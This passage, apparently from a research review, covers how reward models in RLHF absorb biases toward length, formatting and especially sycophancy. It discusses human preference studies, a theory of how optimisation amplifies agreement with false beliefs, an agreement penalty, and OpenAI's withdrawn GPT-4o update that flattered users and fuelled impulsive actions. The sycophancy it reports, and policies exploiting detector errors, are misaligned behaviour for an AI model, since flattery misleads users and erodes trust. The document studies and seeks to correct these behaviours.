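The change carried over to which answers the reward models chose. When they picked the best of 256 answers to a prompt, the chosen answers became shorter on average as training progressed.

### Extra data compared with a style correction

Wang and colleagues also used the forum-trained models as a starting point for ordinary preference training. Their results allow a rough comparison of the two remedies, although they didn't design the experiment for this and the budgets aren't equal.

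They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, which gives about 7,000 human-labelled pairs, with and without the 15 million forum pairs beforehand. They then reported each accuracy twice, once from the raw scores and once after a correction for length, lists, headers and bold text. With $\Delta r$ for the gap between the scores of two answers and $z_k$ for their difference on style feature $k$, the corrected gap is

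$$R = a\,\Delta r + \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k z_k$$

This is a form of post-hoc reward calibration. The accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter models were as follows.

| Test set | HelpSteer2 only | With style correction | With forum pairs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 63.8% | 78.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 62.5% | 81.3% | 74.9% | 84.0% |
| RM-Bench, chat with planted factual errors | 51.9% | 78.3% | 65.1% | 82.2% |
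| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 63.3% | 63.8% | 64.9% |

The correction did better than the forum pairs on both chat tests, but worse on OffsetBias and, by half a point, on human votes. The order was the same for the 72-billion-parameter models on all four tests. Using both gave the highest accuracy every time, so they probably don't fix exactly the same errors.

However, the comparison overstates how well the correction works. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to each test set's labels because they wanted to remove the effect of style from the evaluation. If the wrong answers in a test set tend to be longer, the fitted weights will favor shorter answers, and accuracy will rise even though the reward model scores content no more accurately. A developer correcting a reward model for general use wouldn't have those labels.

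Even so, ordinary preference data improved accuracy only slightly on the test with planted errors. Wang and colleagues trained another reward model on about 800,000 pairs, over a hundred times as many as HelpSteer2 provides. Without the forum pairs or the correction, its accuracy on that test was 57.0%, only five points higher than with HelpSteer2. Results from a third training set, UltraFeedback, provide little evidence about human labels. Wang and colleagues list it among their human preference datasets, but according to *UltraFeedback*, its feedback comes from GPT-4.

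### What different human datasets reward

The source of human data can matter as much as the amount. Before settling on Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. It scored 84.4 on RewardBench with Stack Exchange votes, 77.0 with Reddit votes and 69.0 with Quora votes.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured which traits human labelers favor. An AI model marks, for example, which answer in a pair is more verbose, and the software compares these marks with people's choices. The reported measure, strength, equals the share of all pairs in which people chose the more verbose answer minus the share in which they chose the less verbose one.

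In a sample of 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, the strength of the preference was 0.16 for verbosity and 0.17 for structured formatting. The preference for verbosity was about twice as strong in MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 all judged the same pairs. Its strength was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 for GPT-4. Hiring experts instead of non-experts thus seems to weaken the preference for verbosity, but by less than a fifth. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial topics, people preferred verbose responses, as Chatbot Arena voters did, but they preferred more polite and less casual language.

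In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people disliked the longer answers, which were padded. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often contains more content. A reward model can learn to distinguish length from content only from pairs where the longer answer does not contain more. If such pairs are rare, most additional data will not help with this problem, which would be consistent with the slow progress on the forum pairs where the shorter answer won.

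### Finding the biased labels

An alternative to collecting more labels is to find the bad ones. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with a method that estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's performance on a small trusted set. For training pair $d_i$, the influence is

$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

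Here $\nabla \ell(d_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on that pair, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate it.

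The trusted set determines which labels the method flags. For length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and for sycophancy, 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic answer had won. Someone therefore has to name the bias beforehand, as in targeted calibration, even though this method produces a cleaner set of human labels. About 50 trusted pairs were enough. When the researchers planted biased labels in HH, the method ranked a planted label above an ordinary one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy.

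Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original HH labels. Four people, two of them authors, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the existing labels. For sycophancy, they preferred the answer the label had rejected in 55 of the suspicious pairs and 33 of the random ones. For length, the counts were 47 and 13. Both differences are too large to be chance. But the judges disagreed with the labels on a third of the random pairs in the sycophancy test, so some of the "mislabelled" pairs may be ones on which reasonable people differ.

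It is less clear whether the cleaning improves the reward model. In the dataset with planted sycophancy, Min and colleagues reversed the 6.26% of labels with the highest influence and trained again. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less sycophantic answer was preferred and fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs where the more sycophantic one was. Overall, it rose from 64% to 70%, slightly above the 68% they got from the labels before planting any bias. However, they had used the pairs with the large gain to choose which labels to reverse, so part of that gain may be overfitting to those pairs. The length results are harder to trust, because the reward models trained on the cleaned and the original labels both agreed with the test labels on 49% of all pairs, which is no better than guessing.

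Wu's experiments suggest that labeling errors do the most damage on pairs with similar scores. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to detect such errors, since randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 points. Asking annotators to review their own choices may not help much. When Wu showed 50 people answers they had just rejected as if they had chosen them, they didn't notice in 91% of 200 trials.

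### Using human labels to guide AI labels

Careful human labels are too expensive to collect by the million, so Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a smaller number to guide AI labelling. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people labelled pairs under a strict protocol. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They then searched the unlabelled data for similar pairs, retrieving up to eight for each pair the reward model got wrong and two for each pair it got right with 75% confidence. The language models labelled these in the next round. After eight rounds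 the team had about a million pairs. The second stage involved no human labelling. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human labels helped select pairs from the remaining data.

This directs effort towards a reward model's errors without anyone having to specify what kind they are. On RM-Bench, which tests among other things whether style misleads a reward model, a new model with 3 billion parameters scored 81.1, while the older Skywork models with 8 and 27 billion parameters scored 64.7 and 67.6. Changing the training method had achieved less. Liu and colleagues compared several variants of the older 27-billion-parameter model with modified loss functions, and all had lower average scores than the original. Those modifications weren't corrections for a named bias, though, so the lower scores don't count against targeted calibration.

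The new dataset is more than 300 times as large as the old one and also more carefully curated, so these scores can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality. Liu and colleagues varied the data and left out parts of the process, and they report that both quantity and quality mattered. The scores also don't isolate the effect of human data, because the reward model in the first stage learned from AI labels and the human labels served mainly as examples and checks. The automated search described earlier still found biases in a newer Skywork model.

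## Sycophancy in human votes and its growth under optimisation

More human preference data can correct a bias only if the labellers don't share it. That condition is especially doubtful for sycophancy, here in the narrower sense of unwarranted agreement. On the counterfactual pairs, people chose the sycophantic version more often than the reward models did. If people also reward unwarranted agreement in ordinary labelling, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward it too.

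### Matching the user's beliefs

Much of the case against human votes goes back to 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a weight $\alpha_k$ for each feature to predict which answer people had chosen:

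$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{23} \alpha_k \phi_k\Big)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $k$, −1 if answer $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The model predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so these features predict people's choices almost as well.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. The effects were modest. With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, equivalent to a score advantage of roughly 0.24. People also favoured truthful answers.

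This feature is broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the person's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so a vegetarian recipe for someone who says they are vegetarian would count. The analysis accounts for how truthful each answer is, but it doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher 45% of the time.

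Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of a persuasive answer and a correction with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the people who held the mistaken belief, and they couldn't look anything up, so many of their errors probably came from not knowing the truth rather than from enjoying agreement.

Extra votes help with errors of this kind only when most raters are right. If each rater independently picks the true answer 60% of the time, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time. At 40% each, the majority picks it 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. Raters may also make the same errors for the same reasons, and checking whether they agree can't detect an error they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions that affect many raters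 at once.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later examined whether people favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim the user makes, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). An answer counts as unwarranted agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

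In one of their test cases, a tenant's daughter has become ill after the landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. Sympathy about the mould is appropriate and support for the fake reviews is not, but a measure of agreement alone would count both the same way.

The researchers graded about 42,000 examples from three datasets. HH and Chatbot Arena offer two answers at a time, but Community Alignment offers four, so the researchers split each of its choices into pairs. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for unwarranted agreement.

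| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +2.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +2.0% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +0.1% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Preferred answers are only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones, and the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They also found that people tended to reject answers that challenged a valid claim. This is reasonable, but in a cruder analysis it would look like a taste for agreement.

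The gaps for unwarranted agreement in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because they are small partly due to the two answers in a pair rarely differing on it. In HH, both answers got the same verdict in 85% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, people preferred the answer with the unwarranted agreement 58% of the time, compared with 59% for agreeableness in general. The two figures are 55% and 59% for Chatbot Arena, and 50% and 52% for Community Alignment. The pairs that differ matter most for training, because a pair whose answers agree equally with the user gives little information about how much agreement is worth. In HH and Chatbot Arena, then, people do seem to favour agreement even when it is a mistake.

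The results vary more when the claims are separated by type:

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

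On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a larger gap than for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment the gap was −2.3 points. These estimates may be imprecise, because the analysis covered any category with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way for Chatbot Arena and 11 for Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena preference would still be clear, but the true gap in Community Alignment could easily be zero.

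The gap also varied with the user's attitude. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points when the user seemed to want validation and 13.4 when the user invited criticism. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5, so these voters, if anything, preferred to be corrected. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH.

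The grader is another source of uncertainty. It matched human verdicts on unwarranted agreement in about 92% of the researchers' validation examples, but the preference datasets were harder to grade. Three language models judged which answer, if either, was more agreeable in the same pairs from HH and Chatbot Arena, and any two gave the same verdict in only 54% to 61% of cases. All three still found a positive overall gap in every dataset. If the grading errors are unrelated to people's choices, they shrink the measured gaps, and the real preferences are somewhat stronger.

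### Who votes, and in what role

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the gaps differ partly because the three datasets put people in different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions and vote on the answers, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the voter. HH crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study how values differ, which may have encouraged them to assess an answer rather than react to it.

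In the theoretical paper *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish two reasons a rater may favour an agreeable answer. The rater may find it kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think a correction is wrong. The second reason should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture that labelling by prompt writers produces more sycophantic reward models than labelling by independent raters.

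The conjecture fits the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, but the datasets differ in other ways. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appear in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and about 10% of those from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, which may differ more in how readily they agree with the user. Language doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points.

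American annotators in Community Alignment favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points but disfavoured agreement with contested claims about the user's own character by 14.2 points. A dataset with almost no overall preference for or against agreement can therefore still reward agreement with factual errors. Researchers could isolate the effect of the rater's role by having each prompt's author and an independent rater judge the same answers, but neither paper does this.

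### When optimisation increases sycophancy

A slight preference for agreement in the votes can grow much larger in the policy, and Shapira and colleagues worked out when it grows. For a prompt $x$ that expresses a false belief, they let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with that belief and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of sycophancy is then the average of $A$ over the policy's answers.

Their starting point is the earlier formula for the optimal policy, in which $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy. The new rate of sycophancy is therefore the starting policy's average of $A\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives

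$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(A=1) - \Pr_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)$$

Sycophancy increases exactly when agreement and the exponential of the reward tend to be high together among the starting policy's answers. This covariance condition applies to a single prompt. For a set of prompts, the overall change in sycophancy is the average of the changes for each prompt.

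Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, one can also write the condition as a comparison of two averages. Let $p$ be the starting rate of agreement, $m_1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over correcting answers. The increase is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief. A policy that gives the correct answer with high probability therefore changes little, even if the reward model scores agreement higher.

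For weak optimisation, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, which gives the simpler mean-gap condition. Sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[r \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A=0] > 0$$

Strong optimisation can reverse the effect of weak optimisation on sycophancy, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example like this one. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth, an excellent explanation, scores 3. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.3 for correction. If the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 34% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, but only 7% of the time at $\beta = 2$, because it has shifted to the excellent corrections. Strong optimisation can also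 increase sycophancy when corrections score higher on average, if a few sycophantic answers score very highly.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with the score's rank in place of its size. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. The increase in sycophancy is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scored above every answer that corrects them, even slightly. If 30% of answers agreed before selection, the highest-scoring of 16 draws would agree with the user 99.7% of the time, however small the scoring advantage.

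These results help explain the mixed findings of Sharma and colleagues. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to defer to a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about a poem's author. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, two forms of sycophancy increased: repeating users' mistakes about poems and giving more favourable feedback on work that users said they liked. The same reward model can have opposite effects when the prompts and the starting policy differ, since both determine the covariance.

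### From votes to a reward gap

The next step is to trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ directly show how raters weigh one against the other. Shapira and colleagues measure labeller bias by converting each such preference into log-odds and taking the average:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

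They prove that $B$ equals the reward gap $\Delta$ if the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy if $B$ is positive and reduces it if $B$ is negative.

A majority of votes for agreement isn't enough to make $B$ positive. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 75% of the time, and the rest are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 60% of comparisons, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.04) because a near-certain loss counts heavily. This limits what we can conclude from the percentages in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, which count wins and losses but don't show how lopsided each comparison would be if many people voted on it.

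Real preferences won't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still positive if $B$ is larger than $\varepsilon / (\delta(1-\delta))$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average difference between the true and fitted win probabilities, all of which lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If they lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of $B = 0.5$ guarantees a positive reward gap as long as the average error is below 4.5 percentage points.

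A simple case shows how the steps fit together. Suppose 62% of raters favour the agreeing answer over the correcting one in every such comparison. The log-odds are $\log(0.62/0.38)$, so the reward gap is about 0.5. If the starting policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, the optimal policy's rate is

$$\Pr(A=1) = \frac{0.3\,e^{0.5\beta}}{0.3\,e^{0.5\beta} + 0.7}$$

The policy agrees with the false belief about 41% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 4$. It can therefore agree more often than the raters favoured agreement, which was 62% of the time. In this example, it does so once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.7, even though the reward model represents the raters' preferences correctly.

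More votes from the same raters don't solve the problem. Going from 100 votes to 10,000 cuts the margin of error on the estimated gap from about ±0.4 to about ±0.04, but the estimate is still centred on 0.5. People do prefer agreement, so extra data only makes the reward model's estimate of that preference more precise.

Votes from different people could remove the gap. If a second group favoured the agreeing answer only 40% of the time, the combined votes would split evenly once that group supplied about 55% of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest recruiting more representative annotators, then checking and reweighting the data so that the preference for agreement isn't concentrated where users need correction. Like Min and colleagues' label cleaning, this requires someone to identify the bias first.

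### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that leaves the votes alone and changes the reward. They look for a policy that is no more sycophantic than the starting policy and otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one such policy for each prompt. Training produces it if developers subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief:

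$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the case with 62% of raters, the penalty is 0.5 at every $\beta$. It cancels the reward gap, so the policy again agrees 30% of the time. In the example with a few excellent corrections, the penalty is about 0.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and zero at $\beta = 2$, where ordinary training already reduces sycophancy. The penalty lowers the score of all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the reward model ranks agreeing answers against each other or correcting answers against each other.

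The penalty conflicts with using pairwise agreement to judge whether a reward model is unbiased. In the 62% example, the original reward model correctly predicts the raters' preference and the penalised one doesn't. For padded answers, reward models' scores differed from people's preferences, and a correction could bring the two closer. The sycophancy penalty instead deliberately moves the reward model away from the raters, on the grounds that they are mistaken about the facts or favour agreement too much. Someone has to judge whether they are, because collecting more votes can't settle it.

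The penalty also guarantees only that training won't make sycophancy worse, so a policy that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. Doubling the penalty to 1.0 would reduce the rate to about 5% at $\beta = 4$, but errors in applying it would then do more harm.

Such errors are likely because the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, and the developer must also know which prompts express a false belief. Users often imply their views without stating them, and neutral wording can be hard to tell from mild endorsement. If the penalty falls on prompts where the user is right, the policy learns to contradict correct statements. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may also learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they propose a single value that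 keeps average sycophancy steady across all prompts that express false beliefs.

They didn't test their penalty in training. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, which reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That measure came from a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, although other work has had difficulty removing sycophancy with linear methods.

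More recent evidence suggests that a penalty can help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that adds up weighted scores on a written list of behaviours. The weights were fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which judged answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. A larger penalty substantially reduced the difference between a text's ratings when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. Some difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

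### Measuring the gap in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief, using factual questions with a user's opinion attached. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They chose three public reward models trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and used them to score all the answers.

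The agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Training on human preference data had led the models to score accuracy above agreement on most prompts.

The 30% to 40% figure may overstate the problem, because the two instructions could have changed the style of the answers too. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more assured, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. In one of the prompt templates in their appendix, the user also suggests the correct answer. If the measurement included those prompts, some of the agreement it counted was warranted.

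The direction of the gap did predict whether optimisation would increase or reduce sycophancy. In a best-of-N test on a different policy, larger values of $N$ made the selected answers more sycophantic where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. This supports the theory, although some agreement between the two tests was expected because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and select the answers. A version of the policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

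Sycophancy can also grow when an AI judge replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on rewards from an AI judge that followed written criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one set of criteria emphasised the value and another suppressed it. After ten training steps, the rate of unwarranted agreement was 0.3 points higher with the criteria that emphasised the value. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 points after 1,000, when it was positive for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that the effect of a small bias in the criteria can grow during training, but not how common such biases are.

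### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In a well-known case of this problem, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

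The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, emphasised the role of short-term feedback, which didn't reflect how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

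The mean-gap condition shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 lower than correcting ones, while user ratings score them 1.0 higher. With 20% of the weight on user ratings and 80% on the main signal, the combined gap is −0.2, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. If the weight on user ratings rises to 40% and both signals stay the same, the gap becomes +0.1, and the same training increases sycophancy.

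Thumbs ratings differ from preference pairs because users rate one answer without comparing it with another. But the person rating the answer has usually also written the prompt, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. The episode is therefore relevant to the idea of simply collecting more human feedback. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Memory may also have contributed. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of 14 models, putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, with no further training.

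OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to please users would do well on all of these. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

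OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use and using that score as a reward signal, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

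## Retraining on pairs built or chosen to break a bias

The agreement penalty needs a detector that works throughout the policy's training. Another option is to retrain the reward model so that its scores stop favouring the feature. To do this, researchers have built new preference pairs, reweighted existing ones and added penalties to the training loss. Each method needs a named bias or a test that exposes one, so all of them count as targeted calibration.

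### Counterfactual data augmentation

After measuring how four reward models depart from people on five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the same models with counterfactual data augmentation. This means adding constructed pairs in which the answer with the bias feature always loses. They repeated these steps for each feature:

1. Label both answers in the Skywork training pairs for the feature. GPT-4o did this for structure, jargon and vagueness.
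2. Keep the pairs in which neither answer has the feature.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, and leave the chosen answer alone.
4. Fine-tune the existing reward model on the new pairs, with the original chosen answer as the winner.

The researchers built 1,000 such pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. For structure and jargon, they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data close to ordinary conversations. Step 2 can't have worked as described for length, because they counted the longer answer in each pair as having the feature, and nearly every pair has a longer answer.

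The loss on a constructed pair shows why this reduces a bias and also why it can go too far. Let $q$ be the score advantage that the chosen answer earns through its content, and $b$ the bonus that the reward model gives for the feature. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma(q - b)$$

With $q = 1$, the loss falls from 0.47 at $b = 0.5$ to 0.31 at $b = 0$ and 0.20 at $b = -0.5$. Training therefore pushes the bonus $b$ down, and nothing in the loss stops it at zero or at the value people place on the feature.

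Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The results differed a lot between features. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | Over-rewards | Under-rewards |
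|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 [−43.2, −16.5] | −22.7 [−36.0, −9.4] | −26.3 | +3.6 |
| Jargon | −25.8 [−39.1, −12.5] | −17.0 [−31.1, −2.9] | −21.4 | +4.4 |
| Length | −15.2 [−29.7, −0.7] | −3.4 [−17.8, 11.0] | −9.3 | +5.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 [−22.8, 6.9] | +3.8 [−11.0, 18.7] | −2.1 | +5.9 |
| Structure | −10.0 [−20.2, 0.2] | +4.7 [−5.4, 14.9] | −2.7 | +7.4 |

The last two columns follow from the other two if those come from the same test pairs. For every feature, retraining removed some over-rewards but created some under-rewards, cases where people liked the version with the feature but the reward model now rejects it.

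This trade was more worthwhile where the reward models had often over-rewarded a feature, as they had with jargon and vagueness. On structure, the models had already matched people, who chose the list about nine times in ten, and retraining lowered the models' rate to about eight in ten. On sycophancy, the models started below the human rate and moved further from it. Retraining overcorrected in both cases because the constructed pairs train the models against the feature even where people like it.

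Only the improvements in miscalibration for jargon and vagueness have intervals that exclude zero. The length result is ambiguous because the skew moved towards the human rate but agreement on individual pairs barely improved. The apparent harm on structure and sycophancy could also be due to chance. These intervals are probably wider than necessary, since they treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples although the test pairs were the same. The researchers also capped training inputs at 512 tokens, which may have affected the length result by cutting off padding that came late in long answers.

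The two clear gains also come from a fairly easy test, because GPT-4o used the same instructions to add jargon or vagueness to both the training and test pairs. The reward models learned to resist that kind of jargon, but it's uncertain how well they would resist jargon from other writers.

A small number of pairs seems to be enough to reduce these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 constructed pairs for each. The skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. The length and jargon results are close to those from separate training on more pairs. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, and RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9 points.

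Bharadwaj and colleagues compared each retrained reward model only with the model it started from. They had no control model retrained on an equal number of ordinary human pairs, so some of the improvement could come from further training of any kind. The method also doesn't use human votes to decide how much to reduce the model's preference for a feature. To aim for the human rate, the version with the feature would have to win in some of the constructed pairs, about as often as people prefer it. That would require human votes on such pairs for training as well as for testing.

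### The same budget spent on ordinary pairs

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) included the missing kind of control. They also looked for each reward model's biases before building pairs, instead of choosing the features in advance.

He and colleagues trained a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt with two answers and describe which behaviour the reward model seems to reward in the higher-scoring one. Another language model tests each description by rewriting the answers. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. The explainer was then trained further to favour descriptions that had passed both tests. For one reward model, the share that passed rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for descriptions by GPT-4o.

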